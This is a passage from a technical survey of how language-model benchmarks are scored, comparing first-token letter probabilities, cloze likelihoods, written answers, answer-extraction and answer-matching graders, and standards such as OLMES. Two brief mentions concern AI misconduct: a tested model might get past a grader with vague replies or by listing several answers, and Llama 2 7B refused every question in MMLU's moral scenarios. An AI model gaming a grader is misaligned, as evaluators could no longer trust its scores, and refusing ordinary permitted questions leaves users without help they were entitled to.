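| I (as in "I can't help with that") | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Ranking by letter selects B, which has a probability of 0.06 against 0.04 for A. But the probability that the written reply gives A as its answer is 0.04 + 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.79, against 0.16 for B. The ranking uses only the probabilities of the two letters, which together make up a tenth of the total.

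Ending the prompt with "The correct answer is" helps because it makes a letter a natural next token. The tester then learns what the model would answer if its reply began that way, which is often, but not always, close to what it would write without that opening.

### Mismatch rates for the models of 2023

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter at the start of a model's reply differs from the option that the full reply chooses. They gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions, told them to reply with a single letter, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

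| Model | Replies that disagree with the first-token score | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Every model scored higher when it wrote its answer than when its top-ranked option was used. Comparing accuracies misses most of the disagreement between the two methods, because questions that only one method gets right can offset questions that only the other gets right. Mixtral's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, although the methods chose different answers on 9 per cent of the questions.

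Refusals can have the opposite effect. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method still scored the letter the model ranked most probable. On 414 survey questions about public issues, where refusals are more common, the model's mismatch rate reached 66.2 per cent.

A template can also change the first token more than it changes the written answer. When the prompt included a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85 per cent of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt only asked for a letter first. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

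Wang and colleagues also asked each survey question with the options in ten different orders. The written answers were more consistent than the first-token choices for five of the six models. For the smaller Llama models, part of this consistency may come from refusals, which don't depend on the order of the options. But *Look at the Text* (2024) supports the general finding. In its tests with altered prompts, written answers were more stable than first-token scores except with Mistral, where the two were about equally stable. Mistral was also the only model whose two kinds of answer matched.

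Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared written answers with letter scores and with full-option scores in the hybrid format. These are some of their MMLU results:

| Model | Letters agree with written answer | Full options agree with written answer | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, letters | Accuracy, full options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
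| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.2% | 56.1% | 47.2% | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 81.4% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 84.5% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

With four options, two methods that pick at random agree a quarter of the time, so LLaMA 7B's rankings are essentially useless for predicting its written answers. A weak model's rankings and written answers might differ only because it is guessing, so Lyu and colleagues also compared just the correct choices. For the Mistral model, the correct top-ranked choices overlapped with the correct written answers by only 44.5 per cent when letters were ranked and 73.7 per cent when full options were ranked.

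In the first study, the mismatch was worst in the small Llama 2 model and Mistral was fairly reliable, while the second study found the reverse. The prompts are a likely reason, since Lyu and colleagues' prompt ended in "The correct answer is", which removes the chatty openings that Wang and colleagues had found in Llama's replies. Something else must have gone wrong for Mistral, possibly in how the tester tokenised the letters, since even the base version scored 38.5 per cent with letters and 59.7 per cent with full options. A mismatch rate therefore depends on the prompt and the scoring program as well as the model.

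### Models that reason before they answer

The larger and more capable models in both studies usually had lower mismatch rates, so the problem may shrink as models get better at following instructions, but it has not disappeared. In Guo and colleagues' tests, reading-comprehension prompts from 2026 misled Qwen3-4B. More importantly, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which separates the two measurements in a way that no change of wording can fix.

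If r₁, r₂ and so on are all the chains of reasoning that a model might write after a prompt x, the probability that its reply ends with answer a is

P(reply ends with a | x) = P(r₁ | x) P(a | x, r₁) + P(r₂ | x) P(a | x, r₂) + …

Ranking the options straight after the question uses P(a | x, r) only for an empty r, but a reasoning model rarely answers without reasoning first. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might give "418" a higher immediate probability than the correct "408", and still reach 408 in nearly every reply in which it works through the multiplication. The ranking then accurately measures the probabilities of immediate answers, which the model rarely gives in use.

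A tester can let the model reason first and then compare the likelihoods of the answer letters. This brings the score close to the written answer, since the reasoning usually states its conclusion, but it takes more computation than likelihood ranking alone. The result also stops being repeatable if the model samples its words at random. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) left first-token scoring out of their tests with reasoning because the method does not apply there. They tested eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The percentages from 2024 are an even weaker guide to how a large reasoning model would behave.

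The older comparison still makes sense for base models and for models with their reasoning mode switched off. Sood and Savelka disabled reasoning mode in all their Qwen3 tests.

### When probabilities reveal more than answers

So far, this section has used the written answer as the standard for judging the probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) argues for the reverse when testing knowledge of language. A direct test of subject-verb agreement compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A prompt can instead quote that phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. This requires the same knowledge, but the model must also understand the question and report the result.

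Hu and Levy compared the direct method with three ways of asking, on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks moved step by step away from ordinary prediction:

1. Predict the last word of a sentence.
2. Choose the more plausible of two words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
3. Judge whether a single sentence is good English.
4. Choose the better of two sentences, one grammatical and one not.

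The direct method nearly always did best. Answers correlated more weakly with the direct probabilities as the task or prompt moved further from ordinary prediction. Every model that did better than chance was more accurate on the fourth task, which showed both sentences together, than on the third. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the rule.

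A small test in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, by Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, shows an even starker contrast. Each item has two contexts, such as "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben", and the task is to choose the one that makes more sense before "Aalok and Ben are friends". The likelihood test scores the same final sentence after each context, so length, word frequency and competing wordings cancel out. A second final sentence, "Aalok and Ben are enemies", reverses the correct choice.

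| Model | Likelihood of the final sentence | Asked to choose a context | Asked to rate each from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72% | 53% | 50% |
| MPT 7B | 79% | 49% | 50% |
| MPT 7B, chat | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| MPT 30B | 82% | 49% | 51% |
| MPT 30B, chat | 83% | 51% | 64% |

The scores near 50 per cent reflect a strong tendency to pick the first context. When asked to choose, MPT 7B picked it in 346 of 350 cases, and the 30B chat model did so in 336. These models evidently had information about friendship that didn't show in their choices, much as GPT-2 could have had information about some MMLU answers while always picking A.

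Both studies used models that follow instructions poorly by current standards, and Ivanova and colleagues expect that careful prompts would greatly improve the answers. The advantage can also reverse after fine-tuning, so that the direct method is the one that misses knowledge. White and Arase found this with the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B.

### Training the letters without changing the ranking

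Sood and Savelka's 2026 experiments show that the two can develop separately. They trained Qwen3 models on almost 40,000 HellaSwag items, with all four endings in the prompt and the correct letter as the target. They then tested the models both on picking the correct letter and on ranking the endings in the cloze format. The ranking columns use the plain sum.

| Model | Letters, before | Letters, after | Ranking of endings, before | Ranking of endings, after |
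|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.6% | 78.5% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.4% | 89.3% | 44.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.1% | 95.5% | 55.2% | 55.5% |

The smallest model's accuracy at choosing the answer letter rose from chance to almost 80 per cent, but its ranking of the endings hardly changed. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the style of HellaSwag's generated endings. The models did not apply what they had learned when predicting the endings as text.

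In another version of the experiment, Sood and Savelka added a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of each candidate text into a score, and trained it together with adjustments to the model. For Qwen3 1.7B, the new score was right on 90.8 per cent of HellaSwag items. The same trained model reached only 59.2 per cent when they ranked the endings by log-likelihood per character. Token probabilities can therefore underestimate what a model can distinguish, and a low likelihood score is no better proof of missing knowledge than a wrong written answer.

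### More than two ways to read off an answer

Comparing probabilities and reading the text a model writes are not the only ways to get its answer. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared five methods on questions about what a speaker really means, for example when using irony or metaphor. They had models write an answer freely, ranked the full options by probability, ranked the option labels by probability, had models rate each option, and measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of the prompt and each option.

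No method was best for all four models. Ranking labels worked best for three of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did slightly better when it wrote freely, and that was the highest result in the study. For one of the GPT-3 models, the best method depended on the kind of question. The choice of method mattered more for the weaker models. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that a researcher who tries several methods and reports only one can unintentionally overstate a result, and they suggest choosing the method in advance. The test had only 20 to 40 items for each kind of question, so some of the changes in the methods' order may be due to chance.

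A 2026 study of speech gives a more direct comparison, because people rated what the models produced. Spoken language models continue a recording instead of a text. The benchmark SALMon tests them with pairs of recordings that begin identically, after which one stays natural and the other changes abruptly, for instance to another speaker. The usual score counts how often the natural recording has the higher average log-likelihood. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, had the models continue the openings themselves, and listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. They then checked which automatic score best matched the ratings across seven models:

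| Automatic score | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the whole recording | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood of the half second after the shared opening | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood corrected for the prior | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Judged continuations | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The third score applies the PMI correction to speech, with the shared opening in place of the question. The last score uses a separate model to check whether the continuation sounds more like the natural recording or the altered one.

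Judged continuations match the ratings best on Pearson's correlation, but the corrected likelihood is slightly ahead on Spearman's, which uses only the rank order. When Hsu and colleagues ranked the models separately for speaker, mood, background noise and so on, judged continuations were clearly ahead again, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.48. With seven models, small differences mean little. Still, better ways of computing the likelihood score closed part of the gap, so part of the problem was the plain average rather than likelihood itself.

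The study also suggests why several older models scored better on likelihood than the quality of their continuations warranted. They detected an abrupt change partly from evidence spread over the whole recording, but a model generating speech has to get the next moment right without access to what follows. The same asymmetry exists in text, where recognising a bad ending after reading all of it may be easier than avoiding one while writing.

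### Knowledge and behaviour

Hu and Levy describe the dispute using the distinction linguists draw between competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. People who know a rule still make mistakes when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a language model assigns to texts as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance.

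This view is strongest for base models and closely matched items. A base model's failure to answer a question in the right form is weak evidence of what it learned from its training text. If it consistently gives "Aalok and Ben are friends" more probability after "likes" than after "hates", the information must be somewhere in the model. Likelihoods can also show differences too small to change any written answer, which helps someone tracking a model through training.

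The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction. As Hu and Levy report his argument, a person can recover from a mistake with more time, but a language model can't, so its errors must be errors of competence. Models that reason in writing have weakened this argument, since they often do better when they can write more before answering. They also weaken Hu and Levy's proposal. If a model can find an answer only by working it out, measuring the answer's probability straight after the question will miss that knowledge.

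One argument for testing written answers is that they are closer to how people use models. Lyu and colleagues point out that people do not normally give a model four options, and that multiple choice cannot test how well a model writes a holiday plan or a short story. In their position paper, Balepur and colleagues argue for tests in which models construct and explain their answers, though they would not give up multiple choice entirely. A developer deciding whether a model is ready to answer medical questions needs to know what it will write, because a wrong dose in the written answer could harm a patient even if the model ranks the right dose first.

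Much of the disagreement disappears once a claim specifies whether it concerns how the model ranks candidate answers or what it writes. On well-controlled items, success under either method shows that the model has some relevant information, but failure under one doesn't rule out that the other would have found it. Claims that a model cannot do something therefore need evidence from both methods.

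### Extracting an answer from text

Measuring what models write also introduces errors. When the prompt lists the options, a program has to work out which one the reply gives as its answer. Molfese and colleagues had four people do this for 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected subset of MMLU, then compared their judgments with the results of three automatic methods. The figures are Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

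| Prompt | Search patterns | First-token score | Extraction model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction on the reply | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Reason first | 0.84 | not applicable | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Five solved examples | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The search patterns look for phrases such as "The answer is", and the extraction model is xFinder, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama fine-tuned to extract answers. All the methods work well when the reply has a fixed format, but less well when models can write freely, which is also when models tend to answer better. On science and mathematics questions, average accuracy according to xFinder was 43.6 per cent with a fixed format and 47.2 per cent with reasoning.

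If the extraction patterns miss the answer in a reply, the reply counts as wrong. When models reasoned first, the patterns found no answer in 8.2 per cent of replies, and the models' average accuracy was 57.6 per cent. When xFinder extracted the answers from the same replies, average accuracy was 60.3 per cent. If two papers used different extraction programs, readers could easily mistake a gap of this size for progress.

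Extraction models make the opposite mistake and find an answer where there is none. In one reply, the reasoning pointed to Europe as the source of most Venus figurines, but the conclusion was "B. Africa". The human readers had the label "no valid answer" for such contradictions, and xFinder is trained to use it too. Molfese and colleagues created 1,000 replies in which the conclusion contradicts the reasoning, and xFinder applied the label to 1.9 per cent of them. It applied the label to 10.9 per cent of 1,000 replies that contained arguments for several options.

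A further test used replies that deliberately left the choice open. For one version of these replies on ARC, xFinder still named an option in 67.6 per cent of cases, and 82.3 per cent of the options it named were correct. It was evidently answering the questions itself. An extraction model that does this on real replies gives the tested model credit for correct answers it never gave.

### Matching free answers against a reference

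In answer matching, the prompt contains the question but no options. The tested model writes an answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer. Because the tested model sees no options, it also can't pick the right one without using the question. Chandak and colleagues distinguish this method from the more common use of a model as a judge, in which the judge sees only the question and the reply, so it must know the answer itself.

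They tested the idea on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, because a program can check those answers by rule. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the solutions. Agreement with the rule-based check is Scott's π, which corrects for chance in much the same way as kappa:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark half the answers as correct and agree on 80 per cent of all the answers, chance agreement is 50 per cent and π is 0.6.

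| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching against the reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching against the reference, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging without the reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Model marks each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Model chooses from the listed options | 0.26 |
| Likelihood ranking in the cloze format | 0.07 |

A very small model with the reference does better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. In the fourth row, marking each option true or false gave an accuracy of about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching. But the two methods often counted different questions as correct, so similar totals don't mean that the methods agree.

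The 0.07 for likelihood ranking means that its results were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. This is a harsh test of the method because Qwen wrote out its reasoning in the free answers but couldn't in the cloze format, which Chandak and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the low agreement. The figure is strong evidence against using cloze scores to predict whether a model can solve mathematics problems, but it doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the missing reasoning. Agreement might be much higher on questions of plain recall.

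For subjects without a rule-based check, they used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Two people graded the answers of four leading models and kept the questions that both considered specific enough to have a single answer without the options, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When models compared answers with a reference, the better ones agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other. When leading models judged without a reference, over 80 per cent of their errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Removing the options also lowered scores, by more than 20 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, where the best models tested scored 60 per cent.

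Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more to run than having the models write out a choice from listed options. When given options, models often worked out their own answer first. If it was not among the options, they started again or went through the options one by one, which made their replies longer. Ranking the options by likelihood is still far cheaper than either method.

The method has clear limits:

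- Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Removing them cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics.
- A question with several different correct answers needs a reference for each, and a translation or a summary has no reference that a grader could simply match.
- A model could try to get past the grader with vague replies or by listing several answers. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and recommend reporting multiple-choice scores alongside so that a suspicious gap stands out.

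It has also become practical only recently. When Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, graded answers, its grades agreed with people's grades only about as well as a multiple-choice score did.

### Open models by likelihood, closed models by text

Many well-known models can be tested only by having them write their answers. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. A benchmark that includes closed models must therefore either have every model write its answers or score some models by likelihood and others by what they write.

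*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* mixes them. It contains 1,500 new questions in graduate-level mathematics and scientific computing, each with three options. For open models, the score is each option's log-likelihood per token. Closed models see the three options with numbers and must reply with one number inside a tag. A reply in any other form counts as wrong. The results appear together in one table, from which these are the top five:

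| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written number | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | Written number | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Likelihood ranking | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Likelihood ranking | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written number | 86.5% |

The paper says likelihood ranking makes grading simple, gives repeatable results, and is less sensitive to the order of the options. These are good reasons to trust a comparison between two Qwen models, but they do not make a Qwen score comparable with a Claude score. The paper's conclusion that a gap remains between open and closed models is based on a difference of 1.5 points.

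The scoring method alone can make a much larger difference. Sood and Savelka tested Qwen3 8B, before any fine-tuning, on the harder part of ARC. It scored 90.0 per cent when they ranked the letters and 55.1 per cent when they ranked the full answers by the plain sum. Neither figure comes from written replies or from this benchmark, so the 35-point gap can't be used to correct the scores here. It is also unclear whether the difference in method favours the closed or the open models. The closed models can compare the options, while the open models have to answer without working anything out, but only the closed models can lose a point for a stray word outside the tag.

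Testers could also use the second method on the open models and have them write a number. All the models in the table could then be compared on the same test, and the difference between an open model's two scores would show how much the method matters on these questions.

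## How scoring choices change comparisons between models

A change in scoring can reverse the order of two models as well as move their scores, because the effects of length, wording, letters and format differ from model to model. If a change took ten points off every model, it would not matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better.

### ARC-Challenge with the options shown

ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, is a clear example. Borchmann ran base models on it in both the cloze format, with length-normalised scores, and the letter format. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 per cent in the cloze format and 93 per cent in the letter format, where it could see the options. The table shows the nine models that Borchmann tested without solved examples.

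| Model | Cloze | Letter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.8% | 90.0% | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2% | 91.3% | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.1% | 84.6% | 24.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.9% | 83.3% | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 79.6% | 22.2 |
| Llama 65B | 55.6% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 74.6% | 20.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 53.2% | 79.0% | 25.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 47.3% | 86.6% | 39.3 |

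Every model gains, but by very different amounts. Qwen 14B moves from last place to third, and from ten points behind Llama 2 70B to seven points ahead.

Borchmann argues that many ARC questions require comparing the options, such as one that asks for the best title for a paper on how a forest regrows after a fire. GPT-4o classified 31 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions this way, compared with 21 per cent of ARC-Easy questions. This may help explain why showing the options shrank the gap between the two sets by a factor of up to six. Borchmann concludes that most of the apparent difficulty of ARC-Challenge came from the test format.

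Qwen's score rises by 39 points when it sees the options, but only 31 per cent of the questions require comparing them, and a model gets some of those right in the cloze format anyway. Seeing the options must therefore also help with questions that a model could in principle answer by considering one option at a time. Some of that help may come from picking the option that looks different from the others, so the higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

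The format also affects comparisons over time. Developers rarely state which format they used, so Borchmann tested models in both and checked which result matched the published score. Meta's published scores for its 70B models rose 35.5 points between Llama 2 and Llama 3, from 57.4 to 92.9 per cent, but Meta apparently switched from cloze to letters between the two. In Borchmann's tests, Llama 3 leads by only 6.8 points in the cloze format and 11.7 with letters, so most of the published gain came from the switch.

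Weaker models score lower with the letter format. In tests by Biderman and colleagues, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 per cent on the easier part of ARC in the cloze format and 26.5 per cent with letters, close to guessing. EleutherAI had trained this model on the Pile, its own collection of text. Biderman and colleagues point out that if the GPT-3 paper had made letters the standard, researchers could easily have wrongly concluded that the Pile was a bad dataset and spent months looking for the fault.

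### Rank changes on MMLU

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings of 11 models on MMLU, in the letter format, before and after small changes to the test. The table shows how many of the 55 pairs of models changed order when the prompt contained no solved examples. The counts are based on the accuracies in the study.

| Change to the test | Pairs that changed order | Example of a large move |
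|---|---|---|
| Right answer always A | 15 | Llama 2 7B, 11th to 1st |
| Right answer always B | 13 | Llama 2 7B chat, 10th to 2nd |
| Cloze format | 13 | Yi 6B, 3rd to 8th |
| Rare symbols instead of A to D | 10 | Yi 6B, 3rd to 7th |
| Hybrid format | 8 | Llama 2 13B, 9th to 5th |
| Subject name left out of the prompt | 1 | Llama 2 70B chat, 4th to 3rd |

The first two rows show how much a letter preference can affect results, but no real benchmark puts every right answer in the same position. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Yi 6B and Llama 2 70B chat started only 0.01 points apart, so almost any change could have swapped their order.

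The effect of switching to the cloze format is harder to dismiss. Yi 6B went from 9 points ahead of Llama 2 13B to 1.7 points behind. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that some models are overfitted to the benchmark's style, but they could not check this because the training data are not public. Yi 34B and Llama 2 70B, which began well ahead of most others, kept the top two places in the last four rows.

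They recommend the hybrid format as a compromise because it reduced the preference for particular letters while still showing the options. However, it lowered every model's accuracy and changed the order of eight pairs, and they acknowledge that it is not fully robust.

Rewording the instructions had little effect in this study. However, *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested six open models on several benchmarks, found that small changes to the prompt can change how models rank. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks reduced the rank correlation with the original order to between 0.63 and 0.67 without solved examples, and to 0.73 with them. Even the mildest changes altered the ranking on roughly half the tasks.

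People can also tune models to fit a well-known format. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separators in a particular version of the harness. Such a model can rise in the rankings without becoming more useful to its users.

### OLMES and the better of two formats

A common standard at least ensures that everyone makes the same choices. OLMES, proposed by Gu and colleagues, covers ten benchmarks and fixes the prompts, the solved examples and the cloze scoring rules. The tester runs every model in both the cloze and the letter format and reports the higher score. The table gives the rules and the results for a weaker and a stronger model.

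| Benchmark | Cloze scoring rule | OLMo 7B, cloze | OLMo 7B, letters | Llama 3 70B, cloze | Llama 3 70B, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | PMI | 46.4 | 27.2 | 69.0 | 93.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | PMI | 70.8 | 20.8 | 75.8 | 83.2 |
| OpenBookQA | PMI | 55.8 | 27.0 | 69.0 | 93.4 |
| ARC, easier part | Characters | 78.9 | 27.0 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| HellaSwag | Characters | 78.1 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
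| MMLU | Characters | 40.5 | 28.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 |
| PIQA | Characters | 78.5 | 57.2 | 83.1 | 91.6 |
| Social IQa | Characters | 56.5 | 35.1 | 65.6 | 78.9 |
| BoolQ | Plain sum | 78.7 | 67.5 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| WinoGrande | Plain sum | 68.5 | 50.4 | 84.1 | 79.6 |

For WinoGrande, the tester puts each name into the gap and scores the rest of the sentence. The scored text is the same for both options, so the scores need no correction.

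The table shows why Gu and colleagues use both formats. OLMo 7B would seem to have almost no knowledge of science if it were scored only on answer letters, and Llama 3 70B's error rate on ARC-Challenge would be 31 per cent instead of 6.3 if only the cloze format were used. The better format also changes within a single training run. An improved version, OLMo 1.7 7B, scored at chance on MMLU's letters until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its cloze score was already informative by then, but the letters became the better measure later in training.

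OLMES uses each model's higher score from the two formats, which resolves some cases where the formats rank models differently. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B scores 54.2 per cent to OLMo 1.7 7B's 51.2 in the cloze format, but 52.6 to OLMo's 66.9 when the candidate answers are letters. OLMES therefore compares 54.2 with 66.9 and ranks OLMo higher.

This rule is sensible if a low letter score only means that the model can't use letters. But it also means that two numbers in the same column may come from different tests. For example, Falcon 7B's 49.7 per cent on ARC-Challenge is a cloze score, while the 50.6 per cent of the much smaller StableLM2 1.6B is a letter score. A model that has just learned to use letters may also seem to have gained knowledge. OLMES marks the letter scores, so readers can at least see where this might have happened.

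### Three measures of a useful signal

Qian and colleagues object that the rules in OLMES were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they produce, since a high score isn't necessarily informative. They look for set-ups in which tests on small models help developers choose training text for a large one.

Their main experiment uses 26 models with 2 billion parameters and the same architecture. Each model read 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Some of the training collections came from the web, and others were machine translations from English. Qian and colleagues tested each model at 11 points in its training, using 80 tasks in total, and varied eight aspects of the test. With six Norwegian models, two set-ups gave largely opposite results:

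| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Letter |
| Measure | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Normalisation | None | Characters |
| Common scale for all tasks | Chance is 0, a perfect score is 1 | Standard deviations from the task's mean |
| Average taken over | Groups of tasks | Single tasks |
| Collection ranked highest | MADLAD-400, from the web | A machine translation |
| Collection ranked lowest | A machine translation | MADLAD-400, from the web |

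Answer probability is the average probability the model gives to the right option, regardless of what it gives to the wrong ones. The two rankings put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite order, for a Kendall's tau of −0.6 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). A developer using set-up A would have chosen the collection that set-up B ranked last.

The set-ups differ in five ways, so the example doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. Set-up B is also an odd choice for models this small, because they mostly cannot use answer letters yet. The probability they give the right letter may largely reflect how likely they are to produce any letter.

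To compare set-ups systematically, Qian and colleagues use three measures:

1. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a model's score and the amount of text it has read, averaged over the models. It is 1 if every score rises at every step.
2. Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and chance, divided by the noise. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models. If the best model scores 34 per cent, chance is 25 and the noise is 1.5 points, the result is 6.
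3. Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at successive points in the later part of training. It is high if the model that leads at one point usually still leads at the next.

They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option did better, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows these win rates, averaged over the three measures. The larger models are OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

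| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Letter format | 20% | 38% |
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

The cloze format and answer probability are clearly better for small models. For the larger models, both still lead overall, but not on every measure. From the small models to the larger ones, accuracy's win rate on monotonicity rose from 9 to 53 per cent, while answer probability's fell from 92 to 44 per cent. The letter format's win rate on ranking consistency rose from 33 to 71 per cent.

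Some choices worked well at both model sizes. For the small models, including five solved examples gave better results than including none in 70 per cent of comparisons, and using several prompts was usually better than using one. Combining the best option for each aspect gave a set-up that ranked sixth among the 264 available in all four languages, so a developer loses little by making the choices one at a time.

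Qian and colleagues note that nobody knows which set-up is best, so their three measures only approximate usefulness, and weighting them differently could change the recommendations. They also note that all four languages are European and that only the Finnish and Norwegian tests allowed a comparison of formats. They call the changes with model size suggestive because they had only three larger models, which differ in architecture and training data.

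### Why the right answer's probability moves first

Accuracy improves on an item only when the right option becomes more likely than all the others, so the right option's probability can rise sixfold and the item can still be marked wrong. When the right option is nearly tied with the leading wrong one, a tiny change in probability can flip the result from one test to the next. A small model early in training has many items of both kinds. Scoring by the probability of the right answer leaves out the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that including them weakens the link between scores and training computation.

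Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether such signals lead to good decisions. They trained models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced the better model at the largest size. Ranking the collections by benchmark accuracy at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted the better collection for about 80 per cent of pairs.

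On five of the ten OLMES benchmarks, the probability a small model gave the right option was a better guide than its accuracy for choosing between training collections. Using probability-based measures, Magnusson and colleagues could correctly predict more than 80 per cent of the comparisons on benchmarks such as MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, with 0.01 per cent of the computation needed for the largest models. This is stronger evidence than a smooth curve because they checked their predictions against actual results. But those results were also cloze accuracies, so they do not show that the chosen collection makes a better model in use.

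Developers can also drop the answer options. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) scores how well a small model predicts the steps of an expert's written solution. On the *DataDecide* models, its best measure was correct for over 85 per cent of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target computation. Benchmark accuracy required roughly 10,000 times as much computation as that measure to do equally well. The paper attributes the difference to a model being able to follow an expert's reasoning before it can solve the problem itself.

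### A steady signal can measure the wrong thing

In *DataDecide*, the total probability of all the options, right and wrong together, also beat accuracy at small model sizes on those five benchmarks. That total cannot show whether a model knows the right answer, because it stays the same if the right and wrong options swap probabilities. It mainly measures how well the model predicts the kind of text in the test, which improves steadily with training and evidently goes along with later accuracy.

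Answer probability also has a built-in advantage on non-randomness, because Qian and colleagues set its chance level at 0. For example, if a correct option has 20 characters and a log-likelihood of −10, its log-likelihood per character is −0.5. The exponential of that is 0.61, far above 0. A wrong option with the same length and log-likelihood would also get 0.61, so a model that cannot tell the two apart still seems far from chance.

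Qian and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested each task with several prompts and kept the highest score. In 80 per cent of comparisons, this method did better on non-randomness than averaging the scores, partly because the highest of several scores exceeds their average even when a model is guessing. They warn more generally that a set-up can do well on all three measures while testing only a narrow ability.

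The risk is greatest when the models learned from different text, as in the Norwegian example. If one collection is written in the style of the test, its model will give the right options more probability from the start and may keep that lead throughout training. The signal would then be steady, clear and consistent even though it reflected style. Accuracy is somewhat less affected because the wrong options are often written in the same style as the right ones. Answer probability is therefore safer for following one model through training than for choosing between collections, unless a developer has checked, as Magnusson and colleagues did, that the choices still hold for larger models.

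### What a report must state

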